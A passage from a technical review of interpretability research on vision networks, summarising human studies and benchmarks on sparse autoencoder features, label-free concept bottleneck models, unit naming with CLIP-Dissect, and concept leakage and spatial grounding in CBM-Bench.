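The way the researchers chose features may also favour class supervision. They trained the SAEs on ImageNet images and used an ImageNet classifier to decide which features mattered. ViT-B had already learned to separate exactly those classes. Its most important feature for a picture of a mud turtle may be a mud turtle feature, which is easy to name and click on. Self-supervised training doesn't require such a feature, and a network trained that way might recognise the turtle from a mixture of shell texture, mud and general shape. The comparison of single dimensions in DINOv2 and a class-supervised network had a similar bias.

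There is a good argument for the researchers' choice to use the same 559 images for every network. It gives features that do comparable jobs, whereas a random sample of features might include many that never affect an answer. The classifier also worked well with the self-supervised features, reaching about 84% accuracy with DINOv2 and DINOv3. But this choice means the result applies to the features that matter most for ImageNet classes. Repeating the test with scene categories or medical images would show whether ViT-B's lead depends on using ImageNet classes.

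The study also covered a limited range of network sizes. ViT-S has about a quarter as many parameters as ViT-B, and the study had no small network trained with captions or self-supervision to compare it with. ViT-S scored 5.7 points lower than ViT-B on locating, but this may not be due to the network itself. Both SAEs kept 38 features per patch, but the one for ViT-S had half as many features in total. Its features were therefore active on 1% of patches on average, compared with 0.5% for the others, and could be less specific for that reason alone. The study included none of the largest networks, so it is unknown whether ViT-B's lead would hold in larger networks.

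### The researchers' own checks

Colin and colleagues tested several of their choices. They scored the same clicks again with HSIC, another method for making heatmaps. They also measured how much of the variation in each network's activity its SAE could reconstruct, and trained a second SAE from a different random start to see how many of the original features reappeared.

| Network | Locating, RISE (%) | Locating, HSIC (%) | Variation rebuilt (%) | Features found again (%) |
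|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 69.2 | 71 | 65 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 73.8 | 72 | 80 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 64.9 | 80 | 84 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 72.4 | 82 | 51 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 72.2 | 73 | 50 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 57.8 | 90 | 77 |

The researchers read the HSIC scores as confirming the broad order of the networks. ViT-B is still first, with DINOv2 and SigLIP at the bottom, but ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrinks from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S falls below both DINOv3 and CLIP. On these scores, class supervision has only a slight advantage over the better foundation models in the clicking task. Neither method gives the true location of a feature, so there is no good reason to trust one set of scores over the other.

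The foundation models' SAEs rebuilt more of the activity than those of the class-supervised networks, so poor SAEs don't seem to explain the foundation models' lower scores. The difference could even have contributed to ViT-B's lead, since its SAE left out 28% of the variation, compared with 10% for SigLIP's. Nobody has checked whether the part an SAE misses is also the part people would find hardest to understand, but if it is, the test left out some of ViT-B's worst features.

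About half of the features in DINOv3 and CLIP had no close match in the second SAE, so they depended partly on the random start. When the researchers counted only the matched features, each network's score changed by at most 3.3 points, and the class-supervised networks still scored higher than the others.

The plausibility scores could have been biased, because CLIP was one of the six networks and also scored the descriptions. The researchers repeated the scoring with six other programs that compare images with text. ViT-B always scored highest of the five medium-sized networks and SigLIP lowest, even when SigLIP did the scoring. CLIP led the foundation models when it did the scoring, but fell well behind both DINO networks when a program called BLIP did. ViT-B's lead in plausibility therefore looks more reliable than its lead in locating.

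### Why DINOv3 did better than DINOv2

Colin and colleagues see DINOv3 as evidence that training can make features more local, and so easier to interpret, without labels. Its developers had noticed that patches lose their local detail when self-supervised training runs for a long time. The network's accuracy on whole images keeps rising, but the activity for each patch comes to resemble the summary of the whole image, and unrelated patches start to look alike. Their remedy, Gram anchoring, compares every pair of patches in an image and penalises the network if the similarities differ from those in an earlier, more local version of itself:

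$$L_{\text{Gram}}=\lVert X_SX_S^{\top}-X_GX_G^{\top}\rVert_F^2$$

Each row of $X_S$ is the current network's activity for one patch, scaled to length 1, and $X_G$ holds the same values for the earlier version. Multiplying each matrix by its own transpose gives the similarity of every pair of patches. The squared double bars with the subscript $F$ mean the sum of the squared differences between the two sets of similarities. The activity can still change, as long as the similarities stay the same.

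However, the DINOv3 network in the human study was not trained with this penalty. The developers used it on their largest network, which has 6.7 billion parameters, and then trained smaller networks, including ViT-B, to imitate it. They left Gram anchoring out of this step because the smaller networks showed no loss of local detail. ViT-B may have gained the benefit by imitating its teacher, but DINOv3 also differed from DINOv2 in other ways, including different training images and a larger teacher. Any of these could have made its features easier to locate.

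Other evidence on locality depends on how researchers extract the features. Lin and colleagues found that DINOv3 was worse than DINOv2 at separating objects from the background when they used the keys in its attention layers. *DINOv3* reports the opposite result when the same method uses the network's final output, which is also where the human study's features came from. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) connects a vision network to a language model so that image patches activate features in the language model that already have labels. With this method, DINOv2 located concepts much more precisely than CLIP did, whereas people in the human study located CLIP's features more easily than DINOv2's.

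The scores are also for SAE features, and people may find the hidden units of the same networks much harder to interpret. In the pilot study, 80 of DINOv2's neurons averaged only 0.556, with chance at about 0.5. That can't be compared directly with the 0.71 for its SAE features, because the researchers chose those features for their importance, and because the main text calls the pilot's 80 items "features". If they were single units, people could barely interpret DINOv2's individual units.

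## Label-free concept bottlenecks: people rate trained units against ordinary ones

The human studies so far tested units and features that nobody had trained to match a named concept. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compared 4,505 units trained to match named concepts with 2,048 ordinary units. Raters agreed more often with the names of the trained units. Part of the difference may come from the naming, because the researchers chose the trained units' names in advance but had to guess names for the ordinary ones.

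### Training units on bird attributes

The trained units belong to a variant of the concept bottleneck model, which splits a vision network into two functions. One function, $g$, turns an image $x$ into a list of concept scores $\hat c$. The other, $f$, turns those scores into an answer $\hat y$:

$$\hat c=g(x),\qquad \hat y=f(\hat c)$$

A person can therefore change one concept score and see how this affects the answer. *Concept Bottleneck Models* tested this design on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes-or-no concepts such as wing colours and beak shapes. Here $g$ is a convolutional network with one output unit for each concept, and $f$ is a single layer of weights that predicts the species.

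There are three ways to train the two functions. Joint training minimises the two-part sum from the first section, so errors in predicting the species also affect the concept units. Independent training teaches $g$ to predict concepts from photographs and $f$ to predict species from the correct concepts. Sequential training teaches $g$ in the same way, then trains $f$ on the concepts $g$ predicts, including its mistakes. The ordinary network in the table has no concept units, so its concept error comes from a linear probe.

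| Training | Species wrong (%) | Concepts wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0 | 3.4 |
| Sequential | 24.3 | 3.4 |
| Joint | 19.9 | 3.1 |
| Ordinary network | 17.5 | 9.3 |

The joint model loses the least accuracy, possibly because its concept units can carry extra information about the species (leakage). A concept error of 3% may be less impressive than it sounds, because when most concepts are absent from most images, a model can get most labels right just by predicting "absent" (Panousis and Marcos, 2026, *Clarity*).

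Some concepts are hard to recognise. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, trained linear classifiers to find the bird concepts and scored how well each ranked photographs with the concept above those without it. The median score was 2.3%, against 65.9% for species. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the concept classifiers used features from a small network trained on ImageNet, while the species scores came from a full bird classifier. Still, if a species is easier to recognise than its eyebrow colour, a network may learn to recognise the species and infer the eyebrow colour from that.

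### Replacing human labels with CLIP scores

ImageNet has no concept labels of this kind, and adding them to more than a million images would be very expensive. Oikarinen and colleagues used two other models instead. They asked GPT-3, an early large language model, to list the most important features of each class, the things often seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. For "scuba diver", the features included flippers and a diving tank. This gave about 9,000 concepts for ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

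Several filters then shortened the list by removing phrases longer than 30 characters, concepts too similar to a class name, and concepts too similar to each other. Another filter removed concepts that seemed to be missing from the training images, based on the CLIP scores of the five best-matching images. This filter makes mistakes. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, it removed "legs", although the classes include horses, dogs and deer.

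CLIP also supplied the training targets. For each concept $i$, let $P_i$ be the list of CLIP's scores for that concept on every training image, and let $q_i$ be the list of the new unit's activations on the same images. Training maximises

$$\mathrm{sim}(q_i,P_i)=\frac{\bar q_i^{\,3}\cdot\bar P_i^{\,3}}{\lVert\bar q_i^{\,3}\rVert\,\lVert\bar P_i^{\,3}\rVert}$$

The bars mark lists rescaled to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the cubes apply to each entry separately. The result is the cosine similarity of the two cubed lists. Cubing gives the most weight to extreme values. For example, an image three standard deviations above the average counts as 27, while an image one standard deviation above it counts as 1.

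After training, the researchers dropped every unit with a similarity below 0.45 on held-out images. For CIFAR-10, these were the units for "a bed", "a coffee mug", "a crew", "a house" and "a wheel". They then trained a final layer to predict the class from the remaining units, using only 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class. The ImageNet version reached 72.0% accuracy, compared with 76.1% for the original ResNet-50 and 74.4% for a ResNet-50 with an equally sparse final layer.

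This procedure leaves the ResNet-50 unchanged. Each new unit is a weighted sum of the 2,048 units in the layer before the network's output, so it is a direction in that layer, like the ones Fong and Vedaldi fitted with human labels. The study therefore compares chosen directions with single units. Colin and colleagues found that people recognised directions more easily than single units even when no concept labels were involved, so the trained units might have done better just because they are directions.

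### Naming the ordinary units

Raters also needed a name to judge for each ordinary unit. Like Ke and colleagues, the researchers used CLIP-Dissect, which Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, had developed to name units without outlined images. It takes the 100 images that activate a unit most and looks for a word that suits all of them. The score of word $t$ for unit $k$ is

$$\sum_{x}\log\bigl(1+w_x\,(p(t\mid x)-1)\bigr)-\log p(t)$$

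where $p(t\mid x)$ is the probability CLIP gives the word for image $x$. The weight $w_x$ falls from 0.998 for the most activating image to 0.97 for the hundredth. If the top image doesn't fit the word at all, the score drops by 6.2, while a complete mismatch on the hundredth image costs 3.5. One odd image therefore doesn't rule a word out. The last term, $p(t)$, is the word's average fit to the top images of all the units in the layer, so subtracting its logarithm penalises words that would suit almost any unit.

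Oikarinen and Weng checked CLIP-Dissect on the output units of a ResNet-50, whose correct names are the ImageNet classes. Choosing from the 1,000 class names, it picked the right one 95% of the time. Hidden units are harder to name, since many have no single correct name and the right word may not be on the list. In the early layers, CLIP-Dissect gave the name "zebra" to a unit that probably detects stripes, and "underwater" to one that probably detects blue. It gave the name "music" to a unit that people couldn't describe either.

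### What the raters thought

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw a unit's name and the ten validation images that activated the unit most. They rated how much they agreed that the name matched the images, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Three workers rated each unit.

| | Trained units | Ordinary units |
|---|---|---|
| Number of units | 4,505 | 2,048 |
| Strongly disagree (%) | 4.3 | 6.2 |
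| Disagree (%) | 9.2 | 13.9 |
| Neither (%) | 10.1 | 14.7 |
| Agree (%) | 43.6 | 39.2 |
| Strongly agree (%) | 32.8 | 26.0 |
| Average rating | 3.91 | 3.65 |

In total, 76.4% of the ratings for trained units were "agree" or higher, compared with 65.2% for ordinary units. With so many units, the difference is far too large to be chance. Four of the researchers also rated 100 units from each network without being told which network each came from. They were stricter than the workers, averaging 3.66 for trained units and 3.30 for ordinary ones, but found a slightly larger gap. They may sometimes have guessed the source, though, because GPT-3's concepts for the trained units are often phrases, such as "a high elevation", while CLIP-Dissect normally labels ordinary units with one of 20,000 single words.

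Workers tend to be generous even to bad names. When Oikarinen and Weng gave units random names in an earlier study, workers still rated them 2.61 on average. Trained units scored 1.30 above that level, and ordinary units 1.04 above it. The earlier study also tested 200 units from the same layer of ResNet-50, again with names from CLIP-Dissect, but they averaged 3.50, compared with 3.65 for the ordinary units in the later study. The earlier study used different images to choose the names and a different group of workers. Details like these can evidently change the score by more than half the gap between trained and ordinary units.

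### Better units or better names?

An ordinary unit can get a low rating because its top images have little in common, or because CLIP-Dissect's label fails to describe what they share. In Bau and colleagues' test of AlexNet, raters accepted human descriptions 20 points more often than automatic labels for the same units. That difference is larger than the 11 points between trained and ordinary units here.

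CLIP-Dissect's names can also be improved automatically. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested five naming methods on 100 units from one layer of ResNet-50. Workers marked which images contained the named concept, and the researchers estimated how well these marks correlated with the unit's activation. The average correlation was 0.18 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.21 for the best method, Linear Explanations, with a single concept per unit. Linear Explanations is the only one of the five that fits a unit's whole range of activations instead of concentrating on the images that activate it most.

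But better names would not help every unit. In an automated version of the test, one form of Linear Explanations scored 0.18 when limited to one concept per unit and 0.29 when allowed to combine several (about four on average). Many ordinary units seem to need more than one concept to describe them, as they would if they were polysemantic.

Benou and Riklin Raviv (2025), in *Show and Tell*, ran a small study that comes closer to evaluating units separately from their names. Their network, SALF-CBM, is a label-free concept bottleneck whose units map where each concept appears. To make the training targets, they drew a red circle at each of 49 positions in every training image and scored each version with CLIP, whose scores tend to reflect what is inside the circle.

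Twenty-five people then saw the top five images for each of 20 units from SALF-CBM and 20 from an ordinary ResNet-50. The ordinary units' names came from CLIP-Dissect. For each model, half the units came from the 30% that CLIP-Dissect scored as most interpretable. The participants judged whether a unit's images shared a common concept and whether the unit's name described it. SALF-CBM's units did significantly better on both questions.

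The question about shared concepts doesn't ask about the name, so the answers to it are the best evidence that the trained units were themselves easier to understand. They aren't conclusive, because 20 units is a small sample and a fitting name may have helped people notice what the images shared. A larger study could hide the names or ask people to write names for both kinds of unit.

The filters could also have given the trained units an advantage, since nobody removed the worst ordinary units. The final filter, which drops badly learned concepts, probably had little effect. When Oikarinen and colleagues switched it off for an ImageNet model, the number of concepts rose only from 4,380 to 4,462. Even if raters had given all 82 extra units the lowest possible rating, the average for trained units would have fallen by about 0.05.

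Filtering the ordinary units would probably matter more. Oikarinen and Weng propose a cut-off below which a unit counts as having no simple description, and about 22% of the units in ResNet-50 fall below it. In their ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, units above the cut-off averaged 0.75 and those below it 0.53. The filter still benefits someone using a concept bottleneck, because the final layer never uses the removed units, whereas an engineer can't simply delete a fifth of the units in an ordinary network.

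### Beyond the ten best images

The ten images raters saw are 0.02% of the 50,000 in the validation set. According to *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), showing people a unit's top images is perhaps the most common way to test its name. This test measures the share of those images that contain the concept, which can be high even when the unit misses most examples of the concept, as Gale and colleagues' Monarch butterfly unit does.

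Oikarinen and Weng also checked images that less strongly activated some of the ordinary units that were easiest to interpret. The units' names fitted most images sampled from the top 0.1% of activations, but images from the top 1% and 5% were often only slightly related to the name. The fit declined less for names of colours than for names of objects.

The 2025 study by Oikarinen and colleagues covered the full range of activations. This is difficult because workers mislabelled about 13% of images. If 100 of 50,000 images contain a concept, that error rate produces about 6,500 false positives and only 87 true ones. Labelling every image would also have cost about $600 for each name. The researchers therefore concentrated on images likely to matter, based on the unit's activation and an estimate from SigLIP, and combined the workers' answers with that estimate. The study of 1,000 names cost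 $720 in total.

It is hard to say how bad the correlations of about 0.2 are, because even a perfect detector of a rare concept can have a low correlation. If a unit's activations follow a bell curve and the top 1% of images are exactly the ones that contain the concept, the correlation is only 0.27. Activations in real networks are usually more skewed, which allows higher correlations.

The study didn't include any units from concept bottlenecks, so it can't show whether trained units are more reliable outside their top images. They may not be, because the cubes in the training formula give most of the weight to extreme images. A unit could match CLIP closely on those images and poorly on the rest, and ratings of its top ten images would not reveal the mismatch.

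Panousis and Marcos tested concept bottlenecks on ordinary images by measuring precision, the share of concepts a model marks as active that are present in the image. Several kinds of model, including label-free ones, often achieved high accuracy by using concepts that were wrong for the image. The researchers combined precision, accuracy and the share of inactive concepts into a single score called Clarity. In a human study, this score matched people's trust in the models better than the usual measures did.

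### Explanations of single decisions

Oikarinen and colleagues also asked workers which network gave more reasonable explanations. For each image, the researchers multiplied each unit's activation by its weight for the predicted class and listed the names of the five units that contributed most. Workers compared a list from the label-free model with a list from another network, without knowing which was which. The test used 350 images that all the networks had classified correctly, and three workers made each comparison.

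Workers favoured the label-free model in 64.2% of answers comparing it with the ordinary ResNet-50, and in 65.2% of answers comparing it with the version with a sparse final layer. The researchers then removed all answers from any worker who had contradicted themselves, for instance by calling two lists equally reasonable and then giving a reason for preferring one. This raised the figures to 74.4% and 78.8%. Workers most often said they preferred a list because it was more relevant to the image.

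The label-free model had a built-in advantage in this test. Its concepts came from asking GPT-3 for the features of each class, so a list for "lemon" is likely to contain things people associate with lemons. The ordinary network's lists depended on CLIP-Dissect's estimated labels for its units. A list can also sound reasonable while explaining little of the decision. Workers had no preference between the label-free model, whose final layer is sparse, and a version with a dense final layer. Yet the top five concepts often account for 60–70% of a decision in the sparse model and only a few per cent in the dense one.

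When the researchers generated a new set of concepts with GPT-3 and retrained the model, its accuracy was almost identical (71.9%), but it gave noticeably different explanations for the same images. A rater might find both sets of explanations reasonable. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) describes a similar study that asks volunteers whether an explanation has a clear causal relationship with the prediction. People can judge whether such a relationship is plausible, but they can't tell from a list of concept names whether it exists.

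### How many concepts people can use

A model with 4,505 understandable units could still be too complicated for a person to follow. Ramaswamy and colleagues studied this with 125 people and explanations that used 8, 16 or 32 concepts. Participants looked at a photograph and marked which concepts it contained. A program used these marks to calculate a score for each of four possible scenes, and the highest-scoring scene counted as the participant's prediction of the network's answer. A comparison group saw ten example images for each scene instead.

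| Explanation | Concepts found (%) | Network's answer predicted (%) | Median time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7 | 64.8 | 17.4 |
| 16 concepts | 61.0 | 63.2 | 27.5 |
| 32 concepts | 56.8 | 63.6 | 46.2 |
| Example images | – | 60.0 | 11.6 |

People found a smaller share of the concepts when there were more to look for. The researchers used only photographs for which perfect marking would have given the right answer, so every wrong prediction came from a marking mistake. Concepts were hardly better than example images, which took less time, but the groups were too small to rule out a moderate advantage for concepts. With about 31 people in each group and such varied scores, the 8-concept group's 4.8-point lead has a standard error of roughly 7 points.

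Participants also chose between explanations of different lengths, with longer ones matching the network's answers more often. Most preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a limit of 32. That limit depends heavily on people's preferences, since their ability to find the concepts had already fallen by more than ten points between 8 and 16. The label-free model has 25 to 35 weights per class, close to the recommended limit, but someone comparing two classes may have to consider up to twice as many.

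### Do concepts help people make decisions?

Trained units are most useful when a person can correct them. In one example from Oikarinen and colleagues, the label-free model mistook a strainer for a poke bonnet, a kind of hat. Its unit for "a hat" was active, and setting that unit to zero changed the answer to "strainer".

In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordinary people benefit from this. In one study, 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent. In another, 342 people sorted photographs of sparrows into two species. Each model used only six concepts, such as "striped chest" for the sparrows. Each person judged ten items, and the model classified eight of them correctly.

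| Help from the model | Emails correct (%) | Sparrows correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 73 |
| Answer only | 81 | 79 |
| Answer and concepts | 83 | 82 |
| Answer and concepts that people could change | 83 | 83 |

People were two to four points more accurate with concepts than with the answer alone, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Even when they could change the concepts, people were only slightly more accurate than the model by itself (80%).

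People tended to correct the right concepts. In the sparrow study, they changed 33% of the concepts that the model had got wrong and 5% of those it had got right. But about a third of the people who could change concepts never did. Excluding them raised that group's average to 86%, compared with 79% for people who saw only the answer, a difference that was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

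The people who changed concepts may have been more careful. Bogani and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because leaving out the same kind of people made no difference in the email study. But care may matter more when the task is unfamiliar, as it was with the sparrows. The researchers had also chosen photographs that clearly showed all six concepts and checked the labels by hand, so people could easily see when a concept was wrong. The labels used to train concept units on larger datasets are rarely checked so carefully.

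## CBM-Bench: whether trained units detect the concept they are named after

Raters agreed with the names of trained units more often than with those of ordinary units, but they saw only the images that activated each unit most. If those images for a "red head" unit all show one species of woodpecker, raters would agree with the name whether the unit responds to the red head or to the whole bird.

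This problem is likely with the bird photographs that researchers often use to train concept bottlenecks, because every photograph of a species has the same 112 concept labels, even if the bird's head is out of view. A unit can therefore match the labels perfectly by recognising the species from the whole bird.

A unit like this has poor spatial grounding, because it doesn't rely on the part of the image where the concept is. A different fault is leakage, where a concept unit carries information about the final answer beyond what the concept gives. If the "red head" unit outputs 0.99 for one red-headed species and 0.90 for another, the next layer can use the difference to distinguish them, but someone reading the explanation would see only "red head" for both.

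Poor grounding and leakage can occur separately. If a unit recognises the species from the wings but outputs exactly 1 for every red-headed species and 0 for the rest, it is badly grounded but doesn't leak. If a unit responds only to the head but its output varies with the exact shade of red, it is well grounded but may leak.

### The first warnings

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) tested for leakage by shrinking the bottleneck to a single concept. They used 36,369 X-rays from a study of osteoarthritis, with ten concepts that help doctors grade its severity. If a unit carries only its concept, a network with that unit as its whole bottleneck should predict the grade no better than a model given the concept's true value.

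With joint training, the typical error was much lower, at 0.44 to 0.50 grades depending on the concept, compared with 0.59 to 0.80 for the true values. Margeloiu and colleagues considered sequential training safer, because it trains the units on their concepts before the network learns the final task. But even the sequentially trained networks had slightly lower errors than the true values for nine of the ten concepts.

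They also made saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a unit's output. On the bird photographs, the map for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird, and the map for "leg color" missed the leg. This happened with both joint and independent training. But the published maps cover only a few concepts, and the researchers doubt that saliency methods are well suited to the question.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that sequential training doesn't prevent leakage. Their network had to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, using one unit for "is a four" and one for "is a five". They removed all the fours and fives from the data, so the correct value of both concepts was always "no" and couldn't help with the task. The network was still right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Each unit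 outputs a probability, which varies slightly with how much a digit looks like a four or a five, and the next layer could use those differences.

Rounding each output to 0 or 1 removes the small differences. Researchers call units with binary values hard, and units with continuous values soft. Mahinpei and colleagues compared the two using concepts with no meaning at all, each of which divided the images at random:

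| Number of random concepts | Correct with hard values (%) | Correct with soft values (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8 | 59.2 |
| 10 | 73.3 | 82.7 |
| 100 | 78.3 | 92.4 |

Hard values carried less information, but 100 of them still carried a lot, so a network's accuracy is weak evidence that its concepts are relevant to the task.

Leaving some units free did not solve the problem either. In an artificial task with three independent concepts, the answer was "yes" if at least two were true. A network with units for only two of the concepts scored an AUC of 0.999, although the true values of those two allow at most 0.875. Each unit also predicted the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75. An added spare unit did not reliably learn the missing concept, and the two named units still predicted it with AUCs of 0.68 and 0.69. Leakage also persisted after concept whitening in a test on digits.

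### Hiding parts of the image

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) tested grounding by changing the image instead of drawing a saliency map. If a unit detects red heads, changes elsewhere in the photograph should not affect it.

In their strictest test, they searched for the changes outside a concept's region that most altered the unit's output. The images were simple drawings of squares and triangles, where the shape in one position gave no clue to the shape in another. All the networks identified the shapes perfectly, but these changes could still shift the output by at least 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and by more than 0.9 in networks with seven layers. Stopping training early, penalising large weights and training on altered images did not fix this without reducing accuracy. But carefully chosen pixel changes fool ordinary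 image classifiers too, so a unit could fail this test and still work well on real photographs.

A second test measured the largest difference in the unit's output between real images in which a concept had the same true value. The differences shrank when the training images contained more combinations of concepts. This test is weaker evidence of where in the image the unit is looking, because any mistake raises the score, whatever part of the image caused it.

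The most informative test hid parts of real photographs behind black patches. In bird photographs, hiding the part that a concept described changed the unit's output by 0.113 on average, while hiding an unrelated part changed it by 0.107. For a label-free concept bottleneck, the type whose unit names people had rated highly, the figures were 0.053 and 0.052. In photographs from the COCO dataset, where the concepts were whole objects, the gap was larger (0.144 against 0.095).

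Some of these changes may be small because most concepts are absent from most birds. If the output of a "red tail" unit is already at 0, covering the tail with a patch can't lower it. Raman and colleagues partly addressed this by looking at tail concepts that the network had predicted with at least 75% confidence. Even large patches over the tail changed these predictions very little.

The training labels may explain why. If a photograph has the label "white tail" but the tail is out of sight, the unit can match the label only by using the rest of the bird. Concepts that tend to occur together have a similar effect. Raman and colleagues prove that a network can predict a concept from others it already knows, with an error of at most

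$$\epsilon \le \alpha + (1-\beta)^s$$

Here $s$ is the number of clues from other concepts. Each clue is present in at least a fraction $\beta$ of images and, when present, is wrong at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the time. Suppose five other attributes each occur in half the photographs, and each, when present, predicts whether the head is red with 95% accuracy. The error is then at most 0.05 + 0.5⁵, or about 8%, even if the network never uses the bird's head. The formula assumes the clues are independent, but bird traits are correlated, so the figure is only a rough guide.

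Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023), in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept Based Models*, found that when two concepts are highly correlated, a network may learn one and use it to predict the other. They had promising early results from training a separate network for each concept and giving more weight to images that contain only one of the two. This remedy requires such images. If every red-headed bird in a dataset also has a red throat, training on those labels cannot ensure that a unit named after one of these features detects that feature rather than the other.

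### Birds with one attribute swapped

*SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) separates concepts that occur together in nature by generating photorealistic images of birds that don't exist, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. Image generators asked for such a bird tend to draw an ordinary blue jay. The researchers therefore generated two images at once, one of the blue jay and one of any bird with a yellow crown. At each step, the program averaged the two images where they were similar, and it did less of this averaging as the images took shape. The researchers then discarded the second image.

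CBM-Bench started with 500 images for each combination of bird species and attribute. A program that answers questions about images picked the 50 that showed the new attribute most clearly, and people checked a sample. The final set has 38,400 images, covering 33 species and 32 new attributes.

People spotted the new attribute 94.0% of the time, while the best concept bottleneck did so 45.7% of the time. The human score is high partly by design, because the researchers dropped attributes that people found hard to see. But this also means that the networks often missed changes that were obvious to people. For the blue jay with a yellow crown, one network predicted the same list of concepts as for a normal blue jay, including the blue crown.

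### Six supervised designs

*CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) combines tests of grounding, leakage and other properties, and applies them to six kinds of concept bottleneck trained with concept labels. All six use a ResNet-50, and the results are averages over three training runs.

Three of the designs have soft units. The first is the standard concept bottleneck. The second, the concept embedding model (CEM), gives each concept 16 numbers instead of one. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) proposes the third, the minimal concept bottleneck (MCBM), which also predicts each unit's value from the true concept. Training penalises the difference between the predicted and actual values, because a unit whose value the concept alone doesn't predict well must contain something else.

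The other three designs have hard units. The autoregressive version (AR-CBM) predicts the concepts one after another, so earlier predictions can inform later ones. The stochastic version (SCBM) learns which concepts tend to occur together, either separately for each image (SCBM-A) or once for the whole dataset (SCBM-G).

The datasets were the bird photographs, PartImageNet and Pascal-Part. PartImageNet has 158 classes but only 40 concepts, such as "quadruped head" and "car body". Pascal-Part has 20 classes and 89 concepts, many of them small parts such as eyes and ears. This table gives the percentage of images that each network classified correctly:

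| Network | Units | Birds | PartImageNet | Pascal-Part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Soft | 70 | 71 | 80 |
| CEM | Soft | 73 | 75 | 81 |
| MCBM | Soft | 74 | 72 | 83 |
| AR-CBM | Hard | 72 | 9 | 58 |
| SCBM-A | Hard | 73 | 10 | 70 |
| SCBM-G | Hard | 73 | 10 | 52 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | – | 73 | 77 | 89 |

Concept accuracy was between 95% and 99% in every case except MCBM's 72% on birds and 77% on Pascal-Part. But always answering "absent" would be right about 92% of the time on PartImageNet and 91% on Pascal-Part, as estimated from the number of training images that contain each part.

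### How much of the evidence is in the right place

To measure grounding, Alshami and colleagues calculated an attribution map for each concept, which estimates how much each pixel contributed to the unit's output. They then measured how much of the positive attribution fell inside the labelled region:

$$\mathrm{EPG}_k(x)=\frac{\sum_{p\in M_k(x)}A^+_k(x)_p}{\sum_{p}A^+_k(x)_p}$$

Here $M_k(x)$ is the labelled region for concept $k$ in image $x$, and $A^+_k(x)_p$ is the attribution of pixel $p$, with negative values set to zero. EPG stands for energy pointing game. A unit that relied entirely on the labelled region would ideally score 1. If the attribution were spread evenly over the image, the score would equal the fraction of the image that the region covers.

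The table compares the range of scores across the six networks with that even-spread baseline, which is calculated from the average region sizes in the training images. The main results use Grad-CAM, which combines the activation maps of a late layer and gives more weight to those that raise the unit's output.

| Dataset | Even spread (%) | Grad-CAM (%) | Guided Grad-CAM (%) | Input×Gradient (%) |
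|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 12 | 26–40 | 53–68 | 22–29 |
| PartImageNet | 7 | 11–17 | 20–23 | 11–12 |
| Pascal-Part | 5 | 6–7 | 8–10 | 5–6 |

On Pascal-Part, the units did little better than an even spread with any of the three methods, even though most of the networks had about 96% concept accuracy.

However, Grad-CAM has difficulty localising small parts. In a ResNet-50, it usually works on a 7 by 7 grid, with each cell covering about 2% of the image. An eye in Pascal-Part covers about 0.3% on average, so even if a unit relied on the eye alone, at least five sixths of its attribution would fall outside it. Low scores on Pascal-Part therefore reflect the coarseness of Grad-CAM as well as the behaviour of the units. PartImageNet is a fairer test because its parts are larger on average, but most of the attribution still fell outside them.

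Guided Grad-CAM, which gives finer maps, raised the scores on birds to between 53% and 68%. This is the benchmark's best evidence that the units rely on the right region, but it may not show that they rely on the right part of the bird. The only bird regions whose sizes Alshami and colleagues list are outlines of whole birds. If the scores use those outlines, a "red head" unit that relies on the entire bird would get a perfect score. The scores may also be high partly because Guided Grad-CAM tends to follow sharp edges, and most of the sharp edges in a bird photograph may belong to the bird.

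The three methods differ on which network is best grounded. On birds, the rank correlation between Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM was 0.54 across the six networks, and Input×Gradient had almost no correlation with either. Grounding is worse on the two part datasets under every method, but the benchmark doesn't show which design is best grounded.

The swapped-attribute birds from SUB avoid the need for attribution maps. Alshami and colleagues measured how often each network detected the new attribute and how often it correctly reported that the old one was gone:

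| Network | New attribute detected (%) | Old attribute reported absent (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 28 | 61 |
| CEM | 33 | 52 |
| MCBM | 33 | 59 |
| AR-CBM | 34 | 50 |
| SCBM-A | 34 | 52 |
| SCBM-G | 31 | 51 |

Alshami and colleagues describe the scores in the first column as below chance, meaning below 50%. That comparison is slightly unfair, because a network that has learned that most attributes are rare should rarely answer "present". Adding the two columns is a better check. A network that ignored the image and answered "present" at random 30% of the time would score 30% and 70%, and any other rate would also total 100%. The six networks total between 82% and 92%, which means they called the missing attribute present more often than the one that was there, as they would if they inferred the attributes from the species.

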